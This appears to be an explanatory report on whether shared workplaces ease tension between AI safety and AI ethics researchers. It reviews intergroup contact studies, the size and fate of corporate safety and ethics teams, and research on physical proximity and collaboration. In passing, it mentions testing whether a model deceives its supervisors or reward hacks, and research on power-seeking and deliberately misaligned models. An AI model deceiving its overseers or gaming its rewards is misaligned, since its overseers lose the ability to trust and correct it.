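Short contracts may explain why these centres are better known for arguments than for experiments. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper is two pages long and Prunkl and Whittlestone's is six. Two philosophers can write a paper like that between other duties, without a laboratory or access to a company's data. A three-year experiment with dialect-speaking children using an AI tutor would need a large grant, a willing company and researchers whose contracts lasted until it ended.

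## What does research on contact between groups predict?

Research on other divided groups suggests that sharing a workplace will make safety and ethics researchers somewhat friendlier towards the colleagues they work with, but will improve their opinion of the other community as a whole much less. Most of this research concerns ethnicity, religion or disability. Safety and ethics researchers are a different case, because some of their criticisms of each other may be true.

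### Allport's theory

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued that contact between groups can reduce prejudice under the right conditions. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) describes some of the research that existed when Allport wrote. In the merchant marine, white sailors had more positive racial attitudes the more voyages they had made with black crewmates. Two housing projects in Newark put black and white tenants in separate buildings, while two in New York allocated flats without regard to race or personal preference. White women in the New York projects thought more highly of their black neighbours than those in Newark did, and were more in favour of mixed housing.

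Allport did not expect people to become tolerant just because they were near each other. With casual contact, he warned, "the more contact the more trouble". He named four conditions that make a good result more likely:

- The groups have equal status in the situation, even if they don't have it elsewhere.
- They want the same result.
- They cooperate to get it.
- Authorities, law or custom support the contact.

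In *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?*, Pettigrew and Tropp (2008) later tested three explanations: people learn about the other group, become less anxious about meeting them, or begin to see things from their point of view. At Calder, Ana might learn that fairness research involves a lot of mathematics, stop dreading Joseph's questions in meetings, or understand why he is so angry about a chatbot that fails people who talk like his family. Lower anxiety and greater empathy explained more of the reduction in prejudice than knowledge did. If that also holds at Calder, lunchtime talks would help less than a project on which Ana and Joseph see each other every day.

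The psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed another mechanism, a shared identity. If Ana and Joseph come to think of themselves as "the people who test Calder's models", each may give the other some of the goodwill they used to keep for their own group. That could also create a new division between the testers and the people who train the models.

### How large is the effect?

For their 2006 analysis, Pettigrew and Tropp combined 515 studies of about 250,000 people in 38 countries. People who had more contact with other groups tended to be less prejudiced, but the average correlation was −0.21, so contact accounted for only about 4% of the variation in prejudice. The average correlation for workplaces and other organisations was almost the same, at −0.22.

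Tolerant people may seek out contact. If that explained the correlation, it should be weakest among people who couldn't avoid the other group. Pettigrew and Tropp found that it was stronger for them (−0.28) than for people with a free choice (−0.22), although the link between choice and effect size disappeared once they controlled for study quality. Missing research is a bigger worry. Five of their six tests suggested that unpublished studies had not seriously distorted the result. The sixth indicated that many small studies with weak effects were missing, and after they corrected for this, the overall effect was no longer statistically significant.

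Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, were much stricter and accepted only experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to contact and measured the result at least a day after the contact began. They found 27 such experiments. Contact reduced prejudice in 24 of the 27 comparisons that they could put on a common scale, by an average of 0.39 standard deviations across all 27 (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). But larger experiments tended to find smaller effects, and in the three experiments whose researchers had written down their analysis in advance, the average reduction was 0.016, which is practically zero. Without an advance plan, researchers who measure ten outcomes can report only the two that worked.

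Lowe (2024), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, combined 34 such experiments, with 35,391 participants in 20 countries, and counted only the main outcomes that researchers had registered beforehand. Contact improved attitudes and behaviour by about 0.05 standard deviations, or closer to 0.1 when combined with something else, such as job training. Lowe also summarises a review by Clochard (2024), which found an average effect of 0.22 across 44 papers but only about 0.13 in the 13 studies registered in advance.

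In the earlier example of 100 researchers, where 80 rated their hostility at 7 and 20 rated it at 2, the standard deviation is 2 points. Contact would reduce hostility by about 0.8 points if Paluck, Green and Green's average applied, and by 0.1 points if Lowe's did. Selection alone made a difference of almost 4 points. To reliably detect an effect as small as Lowe's, an experiment would need roughly 6,300 people in each group, far more than any single employer could provide.

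Lowe's average is the least likely to be inflated, but it may be too low for close colleagues. The experiments behind it ranged from a few minutes' conversation on a doorstep to over 1,000 hours together in Norwegian military training, and working on a mixed team is much more like the military training. Most AI researchers are over 25, and Paluck, Green and Green found few studies of adults in that age group, none of which dealt with racial or ethnic prejudice.

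### Teammates, opponents and strangers

*Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) describes an experiment in amateur football leagues for people who had fled the Islamic State. Mousa gave each Christian team three extra players and randomly chose whether they would be Muslims or other Christians. After the two-month season, Christians with Muslim teammates were 13 percentage points more likely than those on all-Christian teams to say they would join a mixed team in future, and 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim on another team for a sportsmanship award. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims every week.

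Mousa found little change away from football. She gave every player a voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city 40 minutes away, and invited them all to a mixed dinner. Christians who had played with Muslims were not detectably more likely to use the voucher or come to the dinner, and they were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours. With at most 459 Christian players, Mousa could have missed small effects, but the contrast with the results on the pitch is large.

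This result would worry me most at Calder, because safety and ethics researchers are largely quarrelling with strangers. Ana might recommend one of Joseph's teammates for promotion and still dismiss a FAccT paper by somebody she has never met. In 2006, Pettigrew and Tropp were more optimistic, because the studies they collected showed nearly as strong a link between contact and attitudes to the whole group (−0.21) as between contact and attitudes to the people met (−0.23). Lowe's evidence is better controlled than theirs, and it supports Mousa's finding that contact improves relations with the people met more than with the rest of their group. Mousa also noticed that players on the most successful mixed teams became more tolerant of Muslim strangers. She had not planned that analysis in advance, but it is a reason to give a new mixed team a project that it can finish.

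The effect of contact can depend on whether people are teammates or opponents. In *Types of Contact* (2021), Lowe randomly assigned Indian men from different castes to be one or the other in cricket leagues. Teammates made more friends across castes and showed less favouritism towards their own. Men who had played against other castes generally had less to do with them afterwards. The leagues did more good than harm overall. In a summary by the American Economic Association, Lowe recommends small group projects whose members "succeed and fail together". An employer can accidentally turn teams into opponents, for example by telling Ana's and Joseph's teams that only one of them can hire this year.

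People who stay in separate groups may also become less tolerant. In northern Nigeria, Scacco and Warren (2018) gave Christian and Muslim men 16 weeks of computer training, some in mixed classes and some in separate ones. Paluck, Green and Green report that the mixed classes did not change prejudice. Men in mixed classes discriminated less than men in separate classes, but only because the separate classes had increased discrimination compared with no class at all. If Calder's mixed team were friendlier than its separate teams, the managers would need to check whether the separate teams had become more hostile before crediting the mixing.

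Negative contact seems to harm attitudes more than positive contact improves them, especially when people can avoid the other group, according to a 2024 meta-analysis by the psychologist Stefania Paolini and colleagues. If Joseph's manager dismisses Ana's model in a meeting, it may take several pleasant meetings to repair the damage. Contact without conversation can also backfire. Non-Hispanic passengers at American commuter stations became more prejudiced after a researcher placed Spanish speakers, whom they never talked to, on the platform. An employer may therefore gain nothing by putting two communities in one building and leaving them alone.

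### Would Calder meet the four conditions?

If 36 of Calder's staff were safety researchers and 9 were ethics researchers, equal status would probably be the hardest condition to meet. Ana and Joseph could have the same salary and job title and still be unequal on their project if her results can delay a release and his can only add a page to the report.

Managers can try to create equal status instead of assuming it exists. In a 1972 experiment, Cohen and Roper put black and white schoolboys in groups of four to play a strategy game. They prepared the boys differently to change how each side saw the other's status. Calder might ask Joseph to teach Ana's team a method they will need for the project. Cohen and Roper did not measure prejudice, though, so their experiment can serve as a model for changing status, but it doesn't show that doing so makes people more tolerant.

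Ana and Joseph have a common goal if both want to know whether a new model is fit for release. They don't really have one if the vice-president asks Ana whether the model deceives its supervisors and Joseph whether it works poorly for dialect speakers, but never asks them for a joint conclusion. Competing for the same jobs can also undermine a common goal.

Cooperation requires work that neither researcher can complete alone, like the filter that Ana had to retrain because of Joseph's results. Writing separate chapters of the same report gives them a shared deadline but doesn't require them to cooperate.

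Support from authority is the easiest of Allport's conditions to arrange, since the vice-president can announce the project, attend its meetings and reward both of them for it. Pettigrew and Tropp had 134 samples from programmes meant to meet these conditions, all with official backing. Those with no other condition had an average correlation of −0.286, almost the same as the −0.290 for those with two or more. But these programmes were structured to bring groups together, and the average company reorganisation is not, so the result doesn't show that a supportive memo is enough.

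The 134 samples showed a stronger link between contact and lower prejudice than the rest (−0.29 against −0.20), so the conditions probably help in combination. Pettigrew and Tropp could not show that equal status, common goals or cooperation had a separate effect. No experiment in Paluck, Green and Green's review deliberately varied the conditions, and many reports gave too little detail to tell whether the groups had been equals. *Rearranging the Desk Chairs*, a study based on a large field experiment in ethnic relations, calls the theory's conditions vague. Lowe adds that a failure to meet the conditions does not explain the small effects in his analysis, because most of the experiments met most or all of the four. Calder should try to meet them anyway, since they are sensible ways to run a project, but it can't count on a large change in attitudes as a result.

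### Four times as many ties

Even if all 45 researchers were keen to know the other side, they could not all have the same amount of contact. Every tie between the communities has a safety researcher at one end and an ethics researcher at the other, so both sides have the same total number of ties, *T*. The ethics researchers share that total among 9 people and the safety researchers share it among 36:

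(*T* ÷ 9) ÷ (*T* ÷ 36) = 36 ÷ 9 = 4

The average ethics researcher therefore has four times as many ties to the other community as the average safety researcher, however many ties there are.

| Ties between the communities | Average per safety researcher | Average per ethics researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 36 | 1 | 4 |
| 108 | 3 | 12 |
| 324 (everyone knows everyone) | 9 | 36 |

If keeping up a tie takes an hour a week, Ana can comfortably keep up three. To do his share, Joseph would have to spend 12 hours a week with safety researchers, nearly a third of his job. If he and his eight colleagues could manage only three ties each, they would have 27 in total, and at least nine safety researchers would have none.

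Bad encounters are spread just as unevenly. If one in 12 of the 108 ties turns bad, there will be nine bad ties, or one for every ethics researcher but only one for every four safety researchers. If bad contact has more influence than good, Joseph's colleagues could become more hostile while Ana's become less so, and the company-wide average might hide both changes. But Ana judges ethics researchers by the three she knows, so one unpleasant colleague would affect her opinion of the field a great deal.

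Calder can't avoid this by rearranging its teams. It could form nine teams, each with four safety researchers and one ethics researcher. Everybody would work with someone from the other community, but no ethics researcher would have a teammate from their own. Or it could form three teams, each with three safety researchers and three ethics researchers. Neither side would be outnumbered on those teams, but 27 of the 36 safety researchers would have no ethics researcher on their team.

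Mousa faced a similar choice and kept Muslims to about a quarter of each squad, partly to make the Christians more comfortable. She measured the main effects only on Christians, so her results are a poor guide to the experience of being in the minority, although the Muslim players did not become more prejudiced. She also cites evidence that contact has weaker effects on members of minorities. That research is about minorities in society, not people outnumbered in an office. If the same pattern holds at Calder, the ethics researchers would benefit least from each hour of contact, even though they would have the most of it.

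### A disagreement is not a prejudice

FORRT's *Intergroup Contact Theory*, a textbook chapter, defines prejudice as a negative attitude towards a group and its members, often based on stereotypes rather than direct experience. If Ana assumes that fairness researchers can't do mathematics, a month with Joseph could correct her. But Joseph may think that Calder spends too much on improbable disasters. That is an opinion about evidence and money, and it may be right, so he shouldn't give it up just because he has come to like Ana.

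Contact could even confirm a complaint. Joseph might learn that Ana's team does get first choice of the company's computing power, and Ana that Joseph would close her project if he could. Both would know more, but a survey that counted every negative answer as hostility would make contact look like a failure. Contact theory predicts at most that each will think the other more competent and honest, not that they will agree.

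Contact may also make people too agreeable. In *The Irony of Harmony* (2009), Saguy and colleagues had a more powerful and a less powerful group talk about what they had in common. Members of the weaker group then expected fairer treatment than the stronger group gave them. Joseph might similarly stop asking about computing power once he gets on well with Ana's team, even though the allocation hasn't changed.

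The two communities also differ from the groups in most contact studies because people choose their field, build a reputation in it and can leave it. Pettigrew and Tropp included only face-to-face contact between members of clearly defined groups, but safety and ethics are not clearly defined, and many researchers fit neither group neatly. The closest comparison in Lowe's collection may be three experiments on online contact with supporters of a rival political party, because those people also disagree about real questions.

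No published study seems to have tested whether contact reduces prejudice between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. If it does, a safety researcher who works with an ethics researcher should first come to think better of that colleague. Her opinion of ethics researchers she has never met should improve less, if at all, and her estimate of the risk of extinction need not change.

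## Are safety and ethics staff equals within one employer?

Safety and ethics staff are probably not equals within one employer, as far as outsiders can tell. Anthropic appears to have many more researchers working on safety than on AI's social effects, and its known model delays were over safety concerns. But it has let its researchers who study social effects publish embarrassing findings, and companies have broken up safety teams as well as ethics teams, often while concentrating on their main products.

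### Headcount

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team had nine members at the end of 2025, in a company of more than 2,000 people. The team began with only Deep Ganguli and still had just three members in 2023, according to Field's (2025) profile in The Verge, *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything*. Field found no direct equivalent at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other big competitors, so nine people may be a fairly large team for this kind of work.

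Field gives no figures for Anthropic's safety teams. The nearest comparison is from November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. That is over ten times the size of the Societal Impacts team in the profile, although the transfer came a year later and included security staff. Publication counts also suggest that the safety teams are larger. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page listed 124 posts by the Alignment, Frontier Red Team and Interpretability teams, and 25 by Societal Impacts. A post can take two days or a year, so this five-to-one ratio is only a rough guide to staffing.

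Safety groups are not always large. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, gave Fortune his estimate that the company had employed about 30 people on the safety of artificial general intelligence, of whom only about 16 remained. Microsoft's ethics and society team also had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, but Microsoft was a far bigger company. The EU AI Office's safety unit is only moderately larger than its Regulation and Compliance unit, though few people in the latter are likely to be ethics researchers.

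### Computing power and access to models

Even a safety team may not get the computing power it was publicly promised. In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the promised computing power and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he resigned that it had struggled to get enough computing power.

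Field's profile and the reports on Microsoft and Google give no comparable figures for ethics teams, but such teams often need less computing power. At the price Anthropic gave for its Clio tool in 2024, running it on 1.5 million conversations, the number in the disempowerment study, would cost about $730. Ana might have to train a model dozens of times to find out whether a change stops reward hacking. Calder could therefore give her most of its computing power without treating Joseph unfairly.

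A better question is whether safety and ethics staff can both finish the studies they propose. Most members of Societal Impacts told Field that they lacked the time and resources to pursue all their ideas. For Joseph, the scarcest resource may be money for studies with real people, which some managers take less seriously than benchmarks.

Ganguli values Anthropic's usage data and confidential information, which he couldn't study from a university. His team tested models before release around Claude's launch in 2023, and later focused on how people used the product. Safety teams that look for dangerous capabilities have a stronger case for access to unreleased models, because their results are most useful before release.

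At Google, safety and ethics staff both recently had reason to worry about losing access to information about model development. In September 2026, Google moved a team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. At DeepMind, the team had tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, team members feared that they would know less about what Gemini's developers were doing and so miss the right research questions. Some asked to join research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reports concern about the team's independence and its ability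 to spot cybersecurity threats.

Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on models and products. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news report that cites Quartz, adds that the team is supposed to keep its computing resources, headcount, access to DeepMind and freedom to publish outside the company. If Google honours these terms, the move may do little harm. It is still an odd reversal, because in April 2024 Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that responsible AI teams would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

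The people who test models for biological weapons risks moved along with those who study how chatbots affect their users. Google therefore did not favour safety staff over ethics staff within this team. It seems to have separated people who assess models from people who research how to build them, and the less favoured group included some safety specialists.

### Freedom to publish

Ganguli told Field that his job was to find "inconvenient truths" about AI and share them with the public as well as with Anthropic's leaders. The team has done so at least once, when it published failures in Anthropic's misuse filters that Clio had revealed. Miles McCain, who built Clio, said he was surprised by how open the team could be. Anthropic later made Clio an important part of its safety monitoring.

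Anthropic has to approve the team's work. Ganguli said that in four years he had never felt unsupported by the company's leaders. That is encouraging, but Anthropic's public relations staff stayed with Field throughout her visit and refused to let her see the team's desks. A manager is unlikely to complain about his bosses under those conditions.

Field also worried that an especially unwelcome study might upset Anthropic's delicate relationship with the Trump administration. President Trump had banned federal agencies from buying "woke AI", and Anthropic had publicly opposed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, attacked the company, and Dario Amodei responded with a statement that emphasised Anthropic's agreement with parts of the administration's policy. A report that Claude discriminates against some group could annoy the administration, and a report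 that Claude leans to the left could annoy it even more. Field did not report that Anthropic had suppressed any such study.

The next few months were reassuring. In January 2026, Anthropic researchers published the disempowerment study, which was unflattering to Claude. In March, Anthropic said it was expanding Societal Impacts as part of its new Institute. However, readers can't tell from publications what a company has held back.

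Safety researchers face their own limits on publishing. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on robustness may teach attackers how to defeat a safeguard, and that a method that makes models both safer and more capable may help competitors. Research on how models work internally is easier to publish. Ana might therefore have less freedom to publish than Joseph, even with a bigger team, while Joseph's results are more likely to embarrass the company.

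In 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in a dispute over a paper critical of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Several senior colleagues later left. This one case does not show that ethics researchers are generally less free to publish than safety researchers. A proper comparison would require counting the papers that managers blocked in each field.

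### Seniority and the power to delay a release

Ganguli meets monthly with Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and they often discuss how Ganguli's team could influence the company's products more. These meetings give the social researchers a link to the technical side that the reporting lines do not show. Ganguli does not talk to Amodei regularly. Amodei once messaged him to suggest studying AI's economic effects, unaware that the team was already discussing how to do it. The team's move into Jack Clark's Institute should help it get leadership's attention.

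At Google DeepMind, responsibility staff were also represented near the top. Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, still co-chaired the main review council in March 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page. The move to global affairs still went ahead six months later.

Seniority is of limited use without the power to change a product. In 2022, Microsoft's ethics and society team examined Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. In a memo described in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the researchers found that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own. They suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft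 launched the tool in several countries without doing either. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, but in both accounts the team could only advise and couldn't stop the launch.

Anthropic's delays in 2026 show that safety concerns can postpone a model's release, though perhaps only if Amodei agrees. Safety staff seem to have more influence over release dates because their chief executive shares their worries. If Joseph's chief executive cared as much about dialect as Amodei does about misuse, Joseph might have that influence too.

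### Which teams have companies closed?

Microsoft reduced its ethics and society team to about seven people in October 2022 and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. On 6 March 2023, it told the remaining members on a video call that it was eliminating the team. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said that its overall investment in responsible AI was growing.

Meta broke up its responsible AI team that November as it put more resources into generative AI, Reuters reported, citing The Information. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team* reports that staff who did not join the generative AI group went to AI infrastructure. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* adds that Meta had already laid off some members earlier in the year. In early 2024, Google split its Responsible Innovation team soon after the team's founder, Jen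 Gennai, left her role. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

The closures on the safety side were all at OpenAI. It disbanded Superalignment in May 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. That October, when Miles Brundage resigned as head of AGI Readiness, OpenAI closed the team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. In 2025 it merged the Model Behavior team, which worked on ChatGPT's personality, political bias and tendency to flatter users, into the group that trains finished models.

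Two OpenAI cases from 2026 are harder to classify. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's job as promoting the company's mission of making AI benefit all of humanity. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes OpenAI's description of work to keep AI systems safe, trustworthy and in line with human values. Platformer's description sounds like internal communication, while OpenAI's sounds like alignment research.

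The other case is the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, saying that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. As Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team*, nobody disputes that senior staff now lead the separate subjects. The disagreement is about whether a single team still exists.

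| Date | Team | Field | Known size | What the employer did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oct 2022 – Mar 2023 | Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Ethics | About 30, then 7 | Moved most members, laid off the rest |
| Nov 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Ethics | Not given | Moved members to generative AI and infrastructure, after earlier layoffs |
| Early 2024 | Google, Responsible Innovation | Ethics | About 30 | Moved 90% to trust and safety |
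| Apr 2024 | Google Research, Responsible AI | Mostly ethics | Not given | Moved the teams into DeepMind |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Safety | Not given | Disbanded it |
| Oct 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Safety | Not given | Disbanded it and reassigned members |
| Aug 2025 | OpenAI, Model Behavior | Both | About 14 | Merged it into a training team |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Unclear | 7 | Disbanded it and reassigned members |
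| Mar 2026 | Anthropic, Societal Impacts and two others | Both | About 30 | Combined and expanded them |
| Jul 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness | Safety | Not given | Split leadership by subject; denies disbanding it |
| Sep 2026 | Google, AI responsibility | Both | About 90 | Moved it from DeepMind to global affairs |

### Are ethics staff more expendable?

The full list of closures does not show that ethics teams are more likely to close than safety teams. All three teams that companies broke up through early 2024 were ethics teams, but OpenAI then closed two safety teams, and possibly a third.

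Ethics staff seem to have fared worse when teams closed. The only layoffs in these accounts are at Microsoft and Meta, while the reports on OpenAI's safety teams describe transfers and resignations. This could mean that companies value safety researchers more, or find them harder to replace. Rivals want them too. For example, John Schulman, who led alignment at OpenAI, left for Anthropic within months of the end of Superalignment. But Microsoft was cutting 10,000 jobs across the company at the time, so the timing may explain why its ethics staff were laid off.

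The table also doesn't give a closure rate, because nobody has counted the teams that survived. If the large companies had twelve ethics teams and four safety teams, closing three of each would eliminate a quarter of the ethics teams and three quarters of the safety teams. Reporters pay more attention to a famous team that closes than to an obscure one that survives. And OpenAI reorganises so often that its safety team closures may reflect how OpenAI operates more than anything about safety work.

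Senior staff have left both the safety and ethics sides as well. By August 2026, OpenAI had lost ethics chief Chloé Bakalar, former head of safety systems Johannes Heidecke, and Joshua Achiam, who had led the mission alignment team, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

### Do both rank below product teams?

The evidence for this is stronger because Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice-president, explained the October 2022 cuts. He said that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly, and that Microsoft would move much of the ethics team elsewhere as a result. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined.

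OpenAI's safety teams had similar problems. Leike said on leaving that safety had come second to attractive products. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* reports that in 2026, before it sold shares to the public, OpenAI described its changes to Preparedness as "streamlining". Sam Altman, the chief executive, had asked employees to cut back on side projects and focus on ChatGPT.

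But OpenAI also closed a famous product, its video generator Sora, as part of the same drive. Safety and ethics teams therefore rank below the main product, as does a lot of other work, including less successful products. A team is probably safest when it can show that the main product depends on it.

Anthropic is a partial exception, because the people it moved to safety work in November 2026 came mainly from the teams that train and run its models. Moving them was a real sacrifice for a company racing its competitors, so leaders can evidently change the usual ranking. No leading company is known to have done the same for fairness.

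### How ethics staff gain influence

Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed people responsible for AI ethics at technology companies for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). They call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to persuade colleagues to adopt new practices instead of relying on established rules. The researchers found three main obstacles. Companies organise work around product launches, so ethics is a low priority. They reward progress on metrics, but ethical improvements are hard to measure. They also reorganise teams so often that ethics staff lose the contacts and knowledge they need. People who raise concerns therefore take a personal risk, especially if they come from marginalised groups.

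These interviews took place before most of the changes in the table, but they show why a transfer can do damage even if nobody loses a job. Suppose Joseph has spent a year persuading the manager of Calder's chatbot to test every update on dialect speakers. If Calder transfers Joseph or the manager, the tests may stop, because they depended on an agreement between the two and no rule requires them.

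Microsoft's ethics team also had to build its own influence. A former employee told Platformer that product staff would read the company's principles and not know how to apply them. The team showed them how, and designed a role-playing game called Judgment Call in which designers imagined the harm a product could do. This help was useful, but a company in a hurry can convince itself it doesn't need it. Clio gave Anthropic's social researchers a firmer position, because several other teams now use it in their daily work.

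*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024), by Nur Ahmed and colleagues, analysed more than 6 million peer-reviewed articles and 32 million patent citations. It found that most AI companies had published little or no research on the ethical, social and legal aspects of AI. Leading companies published far less of it than of ordinary AI research, and less than leading universities did. Their patents rarely built on this research.

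This evidence is also dated, since it predates Anthropic's studies of Claude's values and of disempowerment. Counts of peer-reviewed articles also miss much of what AI companies publish on their own sites. Ahmed and colleagues did not compare ethics with safety research. Delaney and colleagues counted safety papers, but they used different sources and selection rules, so subtracting one count from the other would be meaningless. Field's profile is more recent than both studies, but it covers a single team at a company that takes unusual pride in its research on social effects.

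### Does safety work deserve more?

A company might reasonably give safety staff more resources because the risks they study are larger. If Ana's work makes it even slightly less likely that an AI system helps somebody start a pandemic, it could be worth more than anything Joseph does. But Calder can't decide whom to hire next from the size of a risk alone. Calder has 36 safety researchers and 9 ethics researchers, so a tenth ethics researcher might well achieve more than a thirty-seventh safety researcher.

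Companies have not obviously chosen their safety research by the size of the risk either. Human feedback was the most common topic among the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues classified, and only three papers were about whether AI systems seek power. In one paper, researchers deliberately created a misaligned model to study it, and no paper covered ways to control a model that might be working against its developer. A company guided mainly by the worst outcomes would probably have produced a different mix of papers, although improving human feedback may be a good way to prevent a catastrophe, and the count ends in July 2024.

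The other defence is that safety methods are closer to engineering. Delaney and colleagues considered three reasons a company might fund safety research: to improve its reputation, comply with regulations, or make its models more useful. Ana can give a colleague a training method to run the same afternoon, while Joseph may have a finding that somebody else has to turn into a change to the model. Members of Societal Impacts felt this difference, since most wanted Anthropic to use their research more directly to improve Claude.

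Usefulness does not explain everything, because 19 of the 80 papers were on interpretability, which had a less obvious commercial benefit. Ethics work can also be engineering. McCain is an engineer, and Clio is software. Microsoft closed its ethics team even though it included engineers as well as designers and philosophers.

Both defences can justify different budgets, but not ignoring Joseph's results. Equal status is one of the conditions under which contact between groups is supposed to work best, and it applies to the project they share. Calder could give Ana's team four times as many people as Joseph's and still require the vice-president to respond to both teams' findings in writing before each release.

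## Does physical proximity change whom researchers work with and what they study?

Researchers who move closer together become more likely to collaborate and, over several years, to draw on the same literature. The best evidence comes from a Paris campus where laboratories had to move because of asbestos, and from a Harvard experiment that randomized which scientists met. Most pairs still never worked together, and the two studies' findings conflict on whether proximity helps people from different fields. In theory, closer contact can also lead a group of scientists to give up on a good idea too early.

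### Distance and a reason to talk

Thomas Allen showed in the 1970s that engineers talk much less to colleagues who sit further away. *Combining organisational and physical location to manage knowledge dissemination* (Allen, Tomlin and Hauptman, 2008) states that the probability of regular communication falls with the square of the distance. By that rule, someone with a one in two chance of talking regularly to a colleague 10 metres away has about a one in 18 chance with a colleague 30 metres away.

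However, proximity does little unless people have a reason to talk. Allen and colleagues found that few close neighbours discuss technical matters regularly unless they have something in common, such as a department or a project. Calder could seat Joseph next to Ana and achieve nothing if their work never overlaps.

Seating patterns also make distance seem to matter more than it does, because employers tend to seat people together when they already have reasons to talk. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, studied Jussieu, a large science campus in Paris, before and during asbestos removal. Before the removal, labs in the same building were 2.75 times more likely to collaborate than other labs, but the university had tried to keep related fields close together. During the removal, when labs had much less say over their location, those in the same building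 were only 14% more likely to collaborate, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Comparisons between existing mixed teams and separate ones are subject to the same selection effect.

### Do new neighbours start to collaborate?

France banned asbestos from public buildings after a 1996 report on its cancer risks. From 1997, a separate agency cleared the Jussieu campus section by section, moving labs in five waves over 17 years, often at short notice. Catalini used 39,527 publications and campus records to trace each lab's location and coauthors. The moves put 383 pairs of labs into the same building and separated 248 pairs that had shared one.

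He compared each pair before and after a move, and used the other pairs to allow for general trends. Suppose 2% of the pairs that become neighbours publish together each year before the move and 5% do afterwards, while the figure for other pairs rises from 2% to 3%. The estimated effect of the move is then two percentage points, the three-point rise minus the one-point rise among other pairs. This method also removes the effect of lasting reasons for two labs to get on, such as an old friendship between their directors. In a simple comparison of existing teams, that friendship would look like a benefit of sharing a building.

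Sharing a building raised the chance of a joint paper in a given year by about 1.5 percentage points. Catalini describes this as a 3.5-fold effect, but collaboration was rare, with only 0.4% of all pairs working together in a typical year. Among 100 pairs of new neighbours, one or two more would publish together each year.

The increase in joint papers appeared only two years or more after a move. If labs had lobbied for places beside people they already planned to work with, it would probably have started sooner. But Catalini acknowledges that the agency did not assign locations at random, so powerful labs may have had some influence.

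Boudreau, Brady and colleagues used random assignment in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. Harvard Medical School was offering $800,000 in grants for new uses of medical imaging, and applicants had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012. The researchers randomly divided the 402 participants among rooms of about 30 to 40 people, where participants spent 90 minutes discussing posters of each other's ideas. Everyone later received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so the difference between sharing a room and being in separate rooms was meeting face to face.

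Among pairs of researchers in the same room, 0.28% applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of pairs in different rooms. That is a 75% increase, but the study reports a range of 4% to 112%. Only 19 same-room pairs applied together, and about 11 would have done so anyway, so the result depends on roughly eight extra pairs. An early analysis found no difference between reviewers' scores for applications from same-room pairs and their scores for the others.

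Participants couldn't choose a room with friendly colleagues, so friendliness can't explain the difference. But every application needed at least two people, and all participants knew when they signed up that the event was about grants. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about researchers who would rather avoid each other.

New partnerships can also displace old ones. While labs at Jussieu were away from their original locations, the share of their campus collaborators who came from other labs fell by about two percentage points. They worked more with new neighbours, but their work with distant labs fell by more. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between pairs, because many other things changed when a lab moved. Calder could still see the same effect, since Ana may make time for Joseph by dropping a project with somebody on another floor.

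### Across fields or within one?

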